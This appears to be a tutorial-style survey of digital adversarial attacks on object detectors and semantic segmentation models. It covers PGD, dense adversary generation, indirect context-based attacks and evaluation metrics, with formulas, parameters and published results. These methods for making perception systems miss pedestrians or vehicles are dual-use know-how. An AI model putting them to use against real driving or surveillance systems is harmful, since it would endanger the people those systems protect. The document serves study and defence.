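# Digital adversarial attacks on object detection and semantic segmentation

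## What do detectors and segmentation models output, and how is an attack on them measured?

An object detector takes a photograph and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "dog" and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class such as "road", "pavement" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. Both are commonly used in automated driving and video surveillance.

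An adversarial attack on one of these models is a deliberate change to the input image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes the output wrong. Szegedy and colleagues described such attacks in 2014 for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Detectors and segmentation models are also vulnerable, but they have far more outputs than a classifier, which affects both how an attacker has to work and how to tell whether the attack succeeded.

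### From one label to a label per pixel

A classifier with 21 classes computes 21 raw scores, called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. It predicts the class with the highest logit, so an attacker only has to raise one wrong class's logit above the correct class's.

Segmentation models grew out of classifiers. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) rewrote the last layers of well-known classifiers as convolutions, filters that slide across the image, so that each network outputs a grid of predictions instead of one. For example, AlexNet, an early classifier that takes 227×227 images, yields a 10×10 grid from a 500×500 image. They also added a layer that computes 21 scores, called logits, in each grid cell, one for each of the 20 object classes in PASCAL VOC (a standard collection of labelled photographs) and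 one for background. They then enlarged the coarse grid to the size of the input by interpolation. A 500×500 image has 250,000 pixels, so the output contains 5.25 million logits, 21 per pixel, and each pixel takes the class with its highest logit. Tasks with many outputs per image are called dense prediction.

Changing one pixel of the image can change the logits of a great many output pixels, because the outputs depend on overlapping patches of the image. In the segmentation model that Shelhamer and colleagues built on the classifier VGG-16, each cell of the coarse grid depends on a patch 404 pixels wide, called its receptive field, and neighbouring patches overlap almost completely.

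### One image through a two-stage detector

A detector has to locate and classify an unknown number of objects. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a model that does this in two stages. The model is old for the field, but much of the attack literature targets it, and *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls it a leading choice where accuracy matters most.

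For example, a detector might receive a 1000×600-pixel photograph with one dog in it. Its backbone, a stack of convolutional layers taken from a classifier, turns the photograph into a feature map of about 60×40 positions, one for every 16 pixels in each direction. Each position holds a list of numbers that describes that part of the image. Each position also has nine anchor boxes, which are preset boxes in three sizes and three shapes, so the whole image has roughly 20,000 anchors.

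The region proposal network (RPN) now gives every anchor an objectness score, an estimate of whether it contains any object at all, and four numbers that correct its position and size. Two of the four move the centre and two rescale the sides. If an anchor has width $w_a$ and its centre lies at $x_a$, then the horizontal correction is

$$t_x = \frac{x - x_a}{w_a},$$

where $x$ is the centre of the corrected box. A value of 0.25 on an anchor 128 pixels wide moves the box 32 pixels to the right.

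Dozens of anchors overlap the dog, and many of them get high scores. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Ren and colleagues set the overlap limit at 0.7, measured by intersection over union (explained below). This leaves about 2,000 region proposals, and the 300 with the highest scores go on to the second stage.

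The detector then collects the features inside each proposal and computes a logit for every class, including background, and another correction to the box. A confidence threshold removes the weak candidates; Ren and colleagues used 0.6 for the example pictures in their paper. A last round of NMS, applied to each class separately, removes the remaining duplicates and leaves one box around the dog.

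An attacker can interfere at almost any point in this chain. However, NMS keeps or deletes boxes outright and, as *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020) points out, is not differentiable, so gradient-based attacks usually target the scores and boxes that go into it.

One-stage detectors such as SSD skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes directly from the anchors. Anchor-free detectors such as FCOS and CenterNet start from points instead of preset boxes, and some of them output a heatmap with a peak at the centre of each object. According to *BoxeR* (2021), heatmaps reduce the number of overlapping candidates, but some remain for NMS to remove.

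*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a transformer detector with neither anchors nor NMS. It outputs a fixed number of predictions, any of which may be "no object". Training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, so the model learns not to produce duplicates. *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) reports that DETR outputs 100 predictions per image on COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes (Lin, Maire and colleagues, *Microsoft COCO*, 2014). COCO images contain seven objects on average, so most of the 100 predictions are normally "no object".

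All these outputs can be called recognition targets, the term that *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) uses for the units an attack tries to make wrong. A classifier has one target, the whole image. The targets are pixels in segmentation and proposals in a two-stage detector. For a heatmap detector, the natural choice is the points of the heatmap.

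### What the attacker may change, know and want

Write $x$ for the clean image and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the pattern of small numbers that the attacker adds to it. The model receives $x + \delta$. Without a limit on $\delta$ the exercise would be pointless, since anyone can hide a dog by painting over it. So researchers fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and measure $\delta$ with one of three norms:

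- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_0$ is the number of entries that change at all, by however much.

Limits on the $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_0$ norms permit very different changes. A 500×500 colour image has 750,000 values. With pixel values from 0 to 255, an $L_\infty$ budget of 10 lets the attacker change every value by 10, which gives an $L_2$ length of about 8,660. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 has an $L_2$ length of only 255 and an $L_0$ of 1, but it far exceeds the $L_\infty$ budget. Most attacks in this literature that cover the whole image use $L_\infty$. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set $\varepsilon$ to 10/255 in their tests and call it typical. This is the same budget of 10,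 with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access but may be able to send images to the victim and see the boxes it returns, or may build the perturbation on a surrogate, a different model whose weights are available, and hope that it transfers to the victim. Nguyen and colleagues use a third category, grey-box, for attackers with partial knowledge, such as a defence's architecture but not its parameters.

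An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. For a segmentation model, the target can be an entire false map. For a detector, the usual goals are vanishing (the model misses objects), fabrication (it reports objects that don't exist) and mislabelling (it gives objects the wrong class). Researchers use "targeted" somewhat loosely. Nguyen and colleagues count vanishing as targeted, with "background" as the target. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) call a method "targeted", apparently by mistake, although they say it doesn't control which wrong class the model outputs.

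### The basic attack

Most white-box attacks on these models are variations on projected gradient descent (PGD). Training adjusts the weights of a network to make its loss small; PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. The untargeted update is

$$\delta^{(0)} = 0, \qquad \delta^{(n+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\left\{ \delta^{(n)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\!\left( \nabla_x J\big(f(x + \delta^{(n)}),\, y\big) \right) \right\}.$$

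Here $f$ is the model, $y$ the correct output and $J$ the loss. The sign of each entry in the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which a small change to that pixel value would increase the loss. Each step moves every value with a nonzero gradient in that direction by the step size $\alpha$. $\mathrm{Clip}_\varepsilon$ then sets any entry of $\delta$ outside $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ to the nearest endpoint, and the next step uses the gradient at the new image. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the desired output and subtracts the step instead of adding it. A single step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack.

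Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, used the targeted form with $\alpha = 1$, so a pixel value changes by at most one unit per step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, which is about a dozen for a budget of 10. The attack takes little compute because each step needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

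For dense prediction the difference lies in $J$. A segmentation loss is the average of the ordinary classification loss over all pixels:

$$J = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} J_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(x)_i,\, y_i\big),$$

with $I$ the set of pixels. A detector's loss typically adds up terms for class, objectness and box position. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, dividing by the number of pixels makes no difference to the step. The relative weight of the pixels does matter, since all of them have to share one $\delta$, and two pixels can pull the same entry in opposite directions.

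### Scoring the damage

To measure an attack on a classifier, it is enough to count the mislabeled images. A segmentation map or a list of boxes can be partly wrong, so most scores for these outputs are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

Suppose the true box around the dog is 100 pixels square, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels. The IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67.

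For segmentation the two regions are the pixels that really belong to a class and the pixels that the model assigns to it. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels of class $i$ that the model predicts as class $j$, let $t_i = \sum_j n_{ij}$ be all the pixels of class $i$, and let there be $C$ classes. Then

$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{\sum_i t_i}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}.$$

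Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the model classifies correctly. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average of the IoUs for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

The choice between pixel accuracy and mIoU matters a good deal for attacks. Shelhamer and colleagues say that about three quarters of their labels are background. If an attack erased every object, so that the model output background everywhere, pixel accuracy would still be about 75%, which would suggest that the model worked fairly well. The IoU would be 75% for background and zero for the other twenty classes, giving an mIoU of about 3.6%. A similar gap can occur without an attack. One cut-down network in the same paper, which predicts from shallow layers only, has a pixel accuracy of 70.9% and an mIoU of 9.2%. *Efficient Yet Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2017) also advises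 against pixel accuracy because most pixels are background.

mIoU doesn't suit every attack. If the goal is to hide pedestrians and leave the rest of the map alone, a large fall in mIoU would suggest that the attack had changed other classes too. Fischer and colleagues therefore report the percentage of person pixels that changed class and the percentage of other pixels that kept theirs, both measured against the model's own output on the clean image instead of human labels. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the simpler "fooling rate" as well defined for classification but unclear for segmentation, and Nguyen and colleagues left it out of their detector tests because each set of authors defines success differently.

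Detectors have their own score, mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluation sorts all the boxes predicted for that class in the test set by confidence and checks them in order, highest first. A box is a hit if its IoU with a real object of that class reaches a threshold and no earlier box has been matched to that object; otherwise it is a false alarm. At each point on the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision summarises precision over the whole range of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. mAP falls when a detector misses objects, mislabels them or invents boxes, especially boxes with high confidence.

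Whether a predicted box counts as correct depends on the IoU threshold. PASCAL VOC uses a threshold of 0.5, while COCO's standard score averages over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The misplaced box around the dog, with its IoU of 0.67, counts as correct under PASCAL VOC. Under COCO, it passes at four thresholds and fails at six.

Ren and colleagues report that the same Faster R-CNN model, on the same COCO test images, scores 42.7% at the fixed threshold and 21.9% averaged. So if a paper reports that an attack brought a detector "down to 21% mAP", the attack may have halved the detector's score or barely changed it, depending on which score the paper used. No fixed factor converts one score to the other, because the ratio varies between models. The averaged score is 51% of the fixed-threshold score for that model, but 63% for the ensemble that won the 2015 COCO competition,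 which scored 37.4% and 59.0%. An attack can also change the ratio. For example, one that shifts boxes slightly sideways without hiding any objects would lower the averaged score but might leave the fixed-threshold score unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues complain that definitions of mAP differ between papers, but their own table of transfer results mixes two of them, using the fixed threshold for objects of all sizes together and the averaged score for small, medium and large objects separately. They report damage mostly as a percentage of the clean score. In one of their tests, a detector's score fell from 58.1% to 25.8%, which could be reported as a drop of 32.3 percentage points or of 55.6%. Relative drops help when clean scores differ, but they don't correct for different thresholds.

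### Digital attacks and the papers of 2017

All of this assumes a digital attack, in which the attacker changes the pixel values that enter the model after the camera has taken the image. A physical attack adds something to the scene, such as a printed sticker, which has to work despite changes in lighting, distance and camera angle, as well as the limits of a printer's colours. A digital perturbation of a few units per pixel avoids these problems, but the attacker needs access to the system between the camera and the model.

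Research on digital attacks against dense prediction began with three papers in March and April 2017. Earlier work on adversarial attacks had mainly concerned whole-image classification, as Fischer and colleagues noted. Their short paper, published in March, showed how to hide the pedestrians in a segmentation map. The same month, Xie and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and Baidu introduced dense adversary generation, an algorithm that attacks many targets at once. Theirs was the only one of the three papers to attack object detectors as well as segmentation models. In April, Metzen and colleagues presented universal perturbations, single patterns that work on many images. The same four people at Bosch and the University of Freiburg wrote the first and third papers, which Xie and colleagues cite as concurrent work.

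## Why does an attack on an image classifier not carry over directly?

A classifier attack such as PGD can run on a segmentation model if the loss is averaged over pixels. However, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) say in *TsallisPGD* that such attacks on segmentation models often need hundreds of steps and can make a model seem more robust than it is. The difficulties arise because many outputs depend on the same pixels, and because those outputs then go through further processing and scoring.

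### One perturbation for every output

In dense prediction, all the outputs share the perturbation budget that an attacker could use on a classifier's single decision. The pixel changes needed to alter one output can also conflict with those needed to alter another.

A toy example has a perturbation with only two entries, $(r_1, r_2)$, each at most 1 in size, and a model with two outputs:

$$\text{A flips if } r_1 + r_2 > 1.5, \qquad \text{B flips if } r_1 - r_2 > 1.5.$$

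Either output is easy to flip alone. The perturbation (1, 1) brings the first sum to 2 and flips A, while (1, −1) brings the second sum to 2 and flips B. But no perturbation within the budget flips both, because adding the two conditions gives $2r_1 > 3$, which requires $r_1 > 1.5$.

Now suppose the attacker adds the two expressions together and follows the gradient of the total. The gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (2, 0). The second entry cancels, so PGD moves only $r_1$ and stops at (1, 0), where both expressions equal 1 and neither output flips. The attacker would have done better to ignore one of them. (A random starting point sometimes helps. $r_2$ stays wherever it started, so if it starts uniformly between −1 and 1, one of the outputs flips half the time.)

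With a budget of $\varepsilon$ instead of 1, the largest possible value of $r_1 + r_2$ is $2\varepsilon$. Flipping one output therefore takes a budget just above 0.75, and flipping both takes just above 1.5.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, give a general version of this cancellation. They treat every output pixel as a separate task and ask how far a small perturbation can raise the average loss. Under an $L_2$ budget the answer is, to a first approximation, the budget times the length of the average gradient. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on output $i$, for $N$ outputs. If the gradients are independent with mean zero and the same expected squared length $\sigma^2$, the cross terms vanish and

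$$\mathbb{E}\left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \right\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\|g_i\|_2^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The vulnerability then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. For an image with 250,000 pixels, that would be a factor of 500.

Pixels are nowhere near independent, though, and Mao and colleagues also derive a formula for correlated gradients. If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, it simplifies to

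$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$ as $N$ grows. At a correlation of 0.25, a quarter of a million outputs would be half as vulnerable as one, and adding more would hardly change that.

To test the theory, Mao and colleagues took a trained segmentation network and attacked random subsets of its output pixels. As the subsets grew, the average gradient shrank and accuracy under attack rose. The gains slowed once the subsets included many neighbouring pixels, which the researchers attribute to correlation. All of this concerns the average loss, so it applies to an attacker who wants to change many outputs together. An attacker who targets a single pixel can still follow that pixel's gradient, which doesn't shrink.

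### Moving boxes, hard cut-offs and awkward scores

A 500×500 image has nearly 16 billion possible boxes, but Faster R-CNN's region proposal network (RPN) passes on only 300 for classification. Xie and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that detectors are harder to attack than segmentation models because an image with $K$ pixels has on the order of $K^2$ possible boxes. A more serious problem is that the proposals depend on the image. After the image is perturbed, the RPN may suggest different boxes, and the detector may classify those correctly.

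Anchor-free detectors pose a similar problem. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* that changing a pixel's class counts as a success in segmentation, but a detector can still find an object through neighbouring heatmap points after an attack has changed the class of every point that originally detected it.

Detectors also discard boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, lowering one box from 0.95 to 0.65 leaves it in the output, while lowering another from 0.62 to 0.58 deletes it. The threshold gives the attacker no useful gradient, so much of the perturbation budget may go on changes that never push a box below it. Non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps only the highest-scoring of several overlapping boxes, gives no useful gradient either, and removing the best box for a dog may only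 allow the second-best box to survive.

The evaluation metric also complicates the attack, because a PGD loss is a sum over outputs and mIoU is not. Suppose an image has 9,900 road pixels and 100 pedestrian pixels, and a model labels them all correctly. If an attack turns all 100 pedestrian pixels into road, the IoU is 0.99 for road and zero for pedestrians, so mIoU falls to about 0.50. If it instead turns 100 road pixels into pedestrian, the IoUs are about 0.99 and 0.50, and mIoU falls only to about 0.74. Both attacks lower pixel accuracy by one percentage point.

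mAP is even less like a sum, since its ranking makes the damage done by a false box in one photograph depend on the confidence of boxes in all the others.

The choice of loss can make a large difference. Mao and colleagues attacked a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale. A hundred steps of PGD on the ordinary loss reduced the network's mIoU from 48.6% to 10.2%. A hundred steps of Houdini, which uses a substitute loss designed to track the evaluation score, reduced it to 5.0%.

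### Changing one place to fool another

The outputs are also linked through spatial context, the parts of an image outside the object. A blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat, and models that use the surroundings are usually more accurate. But if the prediction for a car depends on the road around it, an attacker can change that prediction by altering only the road.

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested this on segmentation models. They use two masks: $M$ marks the pixels that the attacker may change and $F$ the pixels whose predictions should become wrong. In an indirect attack the two don't overlap. The attacker minimises

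$$\sum_{j \in F} J_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(x + M \odot \delta)_j,\, y^{t}_j\big) + \sum_{j \notin F} J_{\mathrm{cls}}\big(f(x + M \odot \delta)_j,\, y^{\mathrm{pred}}_j\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $y^t$ is the false label and $y^{\mathrm{pred}}$ is the model's prediction on the clean image. The first sum pulls the chosen pixels towards the false label, and the second keeps the rest of the map as it was.

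For their main test, they chose 150 Cityscapes images in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the area and scaled them to 1024×512 pixels. They perturbed only the pixels of static things such as road, buildings and sky, and tried to make the model label every car, pedestrian or other moving object as the nearest background class. They ran PGD for up to 100 steps, stopping once 90% of the targeted pixels had the false label.

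The table compares a fully convolutional network (FCN) of the kind introduced by Shelhamer and colleagues with four networks that gather more context. DRN spaces out the inputs of its filters to cover a wider area, PSPNet pools features at several scales, and PSANet and DANet connect distant positions directly. Each result is the share of targeted pixels that received the false label. In the first column of results, the attacker could change any static pixel by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale. In the other columns, the attacker could change pixels by up to 0.5, but had to stay a minimum distance from every moving object.

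| Network | Any static pixel, small budget | At least 50 pixels away | At least 100 pixels away | At least 150 pixels away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 56% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 79% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 85% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 85% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

The first column is strong evidence that faint changes to the background can remove the objects in front of it from a model's prediction. The distance results need more caution because the largest changes in those runs were typically between 0.25 and 0.38 (roughly 64 to 97 on the 0–255 scale), which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its perturbations as imperceptible. Still, FCN withstood the same budget from 100 pixels away and PSANet did not, although both use the same backbone.

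Using wider context, rather than being more accurate as such, seems to make a network more sensitive to these attacks. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive, but their results fit this narrower claim better. DRN was slightly less accurate than FCN on clean images, with an mIoU of 0.64 against 0.66, yet it was easier to attack. Nakka and Salzmann also trained a U-Net, an older design that combines coarse and fine features. It reached an mIoU of only 0.34, and the small-budget attack succeeded on 76% of its targeted pixels.

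A second version of the attack also selects where to perturb. It divides the static area into patches, 60×120 pixels on Cityscapes, and adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_t \|M_t \odot \delta\|_2$, where $M_t$ marks patch $t$. Because the penalty sums the unsquared length of each patch's perturbation, the optimisation tends to set whole patches to zero instead of weakening them all slightly. The attacker keeps the patches with the strongest perturbations and optimises them again without the penalty. With 95% of the static area untouched, the attack succeeded on 44% of the targeted pixels for PSANet, 21% for PSPNet and 1% for FCN. On PASCAL VOC the figures were 69% for PSANet and 12% for FCN.

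Nakka and Salzmann also trained a single patch for the centre of every image, with a budget of 0.3, to disrupt as much of the segmentation map as possible. On Cityscapes, a patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 60% of PSANet's pixel labels but only 11% of PSPNet's. On PASCAL VOC, a patch of the same relative size changed 8% of PSANet's labels and 7% of FCN's, so small universal patches do not work reliably even against networks that rely heavily on context. Nakka and Salzmann suggest that an attacker could use a sticker on a building to hide nearby cars, but they altered only digital images in their experiments.

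### Context in object detectors

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, ran a comparable experiment on YOLOv2, a one-stage detector. They pasted a 100×100-pixel patch near the top-left corner of a 416×416 image, covering less than 6% of it. The patch could take any pixel values, so it was plainly visible. For each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, they optimised the patch to lower the class's probability wherever an object of that class appeared, using only images in which no such object touched the patch.

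An attacker can also lower mAP by making the detector report lots of false objects on the patch itself, so Saha and colleagues removed false boxes that overlapped the patch before computing the score. mAP still fell from 76.0% to 55.4% when they optimised a new patch for every image. A white patch, random noise and a pasted object from another photograph all left mAP between 75.9% and 76.3%, so merely covering the corner doesn't explain the drop. Average precision fell by about 35 points for trains and 34 for aeroplanes, but by only 5 for dining tables.

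They then trained one patch per class on half of the images and tested the patches on the other half. mAP fell from 76.9% to 56.2%, almost as much as with a separate patch for each image.

The best evidence that context is responsible comes from changes to the detector. When Saha and colleagues replaced the filters in the later layers with 1×1 filters, which can't combine neighbouring positions, mAP was 59.6% with and without the universal patches. But the change also lowered clean mAP by 17 points. A gentler method penalised the detector during training if features outside an object's box influenced the confidence of that detection. This kept clean mAP at 76.1% and raised mAP under attack to 64.8%, even with new patches trained against the modified detector. That recovers less than half of the loss, so either the detector still uses a good deal of context or the patch can also work in some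 other way.

Links between outputs can also help a defender. A false object that an attacker inserts may be inconsistent with the predictions around it, and *Connecting the Dots* (2020) uses such inconsistencies to detect attacks. It reports that detection improved when the false object overlapped a real one more and when there were more proposals to compare. But local attacks can evade this kind of check. Nakka and Salzmann tested an existing method that compares a segmentation model's predictions on overlapping crops of the image. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.89 or more against perturbations of the whole image, but only 0.50 to 0.59 against their adaptive patches.

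### One error, most outputs or all of them

Having many outputs can also help the attacker, because each one is another possible error. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the smallest budget that flips output $i$ alone. An attacker who wants any error at all needs only the smallest $\varepsilon_i$, and adding outputs can lower that minimum but never raise it. Making every output wrong takes at least the largest $\varepsilon_i$, and possibly more if the outputs conflict. In the toy example, each output can be flipped alone with a budget of 0.75, but flipping all of them together takes 1.5.

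Changing at least one output can be much easier than changing all of them. If each of 300 outputs independently had a 1% chance of being vulnerable at a given perturbation budget, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one was vulnerable and almost no chance that all were. Real outputs are correlated, which brings these two probabilities closer together. When neighbouring pixels share features, a perturbation that changes the predicted label of one tends to change others.

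An attacker may need only one error. Missing one pedestrian can matter more than mislabelling half the sky, and dense prediction offers more chances for such a mistake than classification does. Nakka and Salzmann's attack needs more than one error, because it has to change the label of every moving object while preserving the rest of the map. In most of their tests, more than 98% of the other pixels kept their labels.

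Researchers disagree about whether segmentation is harder to attack than classification when an attack targets most or all of the outputs. Mao and colleagues accept earlier findings that segmentation is inherently more robust, and attribute this to the cancelling gradients. Matyasko and colleagues attribute those findings to weak early attacks, citing later work in which segmentation models were as vulnerable as classifiers to stronger attacks. The evidence favours Matyasko and colleagues. At the same budget of 4, the network that Mao and colleagues attacked kept an mIoU of 26.4% under the one-step FGSM but only 5.0% under Houdini, so a weak attack would have made it look much more robust than it was.

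Cancellation may still be real, but its practical effect can be small. Mao and colleagues trained a Cityscapes network to segment the image, estimate depth and reconstruct the image, then attacked all three tasks together. Its segmentation mIoU under attack was 16.4%, compared with 15.8% for a network that only segmented. They report gains of up to 7 points in other tests.

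## How does dense adversary generation fool many pixels or boxes at once?

Dense adversary generation (DAG), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds up a loss over many recognition targets and follows its gradient, much as PGD does on a segmentation model. Unlike PGD, it drops a target from the sum once the model gets that target wrong. It also has no perturbation budget, so it keeps adding small steps until the model gets every target wrong or it runs out of iterations.

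### The algorithm

The attacker starts with a list of targets $t_1, \dots, t_N$, either pixels or region proposals, and their correct classes $l_1, \dots, l_N$. To keep the implementation simple, Xie and colleagues did not try to change targets whose correct class is background.

DAG also needs a wrong class to push each target towards. For each image, it draws a random permutation $\pi$ of the classes that leaves no class in place, and sets $l'_n = \pi(l_n)$. If the permutation sends "dog" to "train", the attack pushes every dog pixel in that image towards "train". This gives neighbouring pixels of one object the same wrong class, which should reduce the conflict between them.

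With $f_c(x, t)$ for the logit of class $c$ at target $t$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[ f_{l_n}(x, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x, t_n) \right].$$

Lowering $L$ lowers the correct logits and raises the chosen wrong ones. The ordinary classification loss has a very small gradient when the model is confident and correct, because the softmax function flattens out there. A difference of logits avoids this problem. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that attacks on logits tend to work much better than attacks on probabilities in some settings, such as against defensive distillation, a training method meant to resist adversarial attacks.

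The trouble with a plain sum of logit differences is that it has no floor. An attack could go on lowering $L$ by making one mislabelled pixel more and more wrong while hundreds of others stayed correct. So at each iteration $m$, DAG finds the active set, the targets that the model still classifies correctly on the current image $x_m$:

$$\mathcal{T}_m = \left\{ t_n : \arg\max_c f_c(x_m, t_n) = l_n \right\}.$$

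It sums the gradients over the active set only and scales the result so that the largest change to any pixel value is $\gamma$:

$$g_m = \sum_{t_n \in \mathcal{T}_m} \nabla_x \left[ f_{l'_n}(x_m, t_n) - f_{l_n}(x_m, t_n) \right], \qquad x_{m+1} = x_m + \frac{\gamma}{\|g_m\|_\infty}\, g_m.$$

Xie and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 on the 0–255 scale. They present the active set mainly as a way to save computation, but it also restricts each step to the targets that are still correctly classified. DAG recomputes the set at every step, so a pixel that flips back to its correct class rejoins it.

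Suppose an image has three pixel values and a model has three targets, one of which it already misclassifies. DAG adds the gradients of the other two, (3, −3, 0) and (1, 1, 1), to get (4, −2, 1). The largest entry is 4, so DAG multiplies the sum by 0.5/4 and takes the step (0.5, −0.25, 0.125). A PGD step of the same size uses only the signs, which gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). DAG keeps the relative sizes of the entries, so pixel values with weaker gradients change less.

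The loop ends when the active set is empty, or after 200 iterations for segmentation and 150 for detection. The set is empty once the model misclassifies every target, even if some targets haven't reached their assigned wrong class. For example, a dog pixel assigned the label "train" leaves the set if the model labels it "horse". This may be why surveys classify DAG differently. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls it non-targeted, while Wiyatno and colleagues call it targeted. "Non-targeted" fits the stopping rule better, although an attacker could choose the wrong labels deliberately and continue until the model outputs them.

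Even the weaker condition can be hard to meet. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) reports that DAG rarely fools every pixel on a dataset like Cityscapes, even after hundreds of iterations, and that the code released by Xie and colleagues stops once 99% of pixels are fooled.

DAG does not remove the conflicts between outputs, but it has no budget limiting the size of the change. In the earlier toy example, where output A flips if $r_1 + r_2 > 1.5$ and output B flips if $r_1 - r_2 > 1.5$, PGD with a budget of 1 got stuck at (1, 0). DAG computes the same summed gradient, (2, 0), and takes steps of (0.5, 0). After four steps it reaches (2, 0) and both outputs flip, though a change just above 1.5 would have been enough.

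The method also needs the correct class of every target. Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, call this requirement impractical when the labels are unknown, especially in black-box attacks. An attacker could probably use a model's predictions on the clean image as the labels instead.

### Choosing boxes in a detector

DAG takes its targets from the clean image, which is a problem in detection because the region proposal network (RPN) may propose different boxes after the attack.

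Xie and colleagues dealt with this by packing the targets much more densely. They raised the overlap limit for non-maximum suppression (NMS) in the RPN from 0.70 to 0.90, so that NMS deletes a box only if the box almost coincides with a higher-scoring one. This increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000.

For example, two boxes 100 pixels square, one shifted $d$ pixels sideways from the other, have an IoU of $(100 - d)/(100 + d)$. NMS deletes the weaker box if they are less than about 18 pixels apart with a limit of 0.70, but only if they are less than about 5 pixels apart with a limit of 0.90. With the higher limit, almost any box that the RPN might suggest later lies within a few pixels of one that DAG has attacked, and the hope is that the error spreads to it.

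Not all of these proposals become targets. DAG keeps one only if its IoU with the closest real object is above 0.1 and the detector's confidence in that object's class is also above 0.1. If a proposal meets both conditions for several objects, it takes the label of the one it overlaps most. (Wiyatno and colleagues describe this rule as keeping a single proposal per object, which would defeat the purpose of dense sampling.)

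This is a heuristic, since DAG only targets the proposals on its list, but it worked in Xie and colleagues' tests. As they raised the overlap limit, mAP under attack fell, both for the detector they attacked and for a second detector with the same architecture and more training data. The attack also converged more slowly.

### Results against the attacked model

The white-box tests covered two fully convolutional networks (FCNs) for segmentation and two Faster R-CNN detectors. Each model had two versions with different training sets. All the test images came from PASCAL VOC, 736 for segmentation and 4,952 for detection. Scores are mIoU for FCN and mAP for Faster R-CNN, in percent.

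| Model and backbone | Training set | Clean | Under DAG | Shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet | 9,610 images | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN, AlexNet | 10,582 images | 48.92 | 3.98 | 48.91 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 9,610 images | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 10,582 images | 67.09 | 4.18 | 67.08 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
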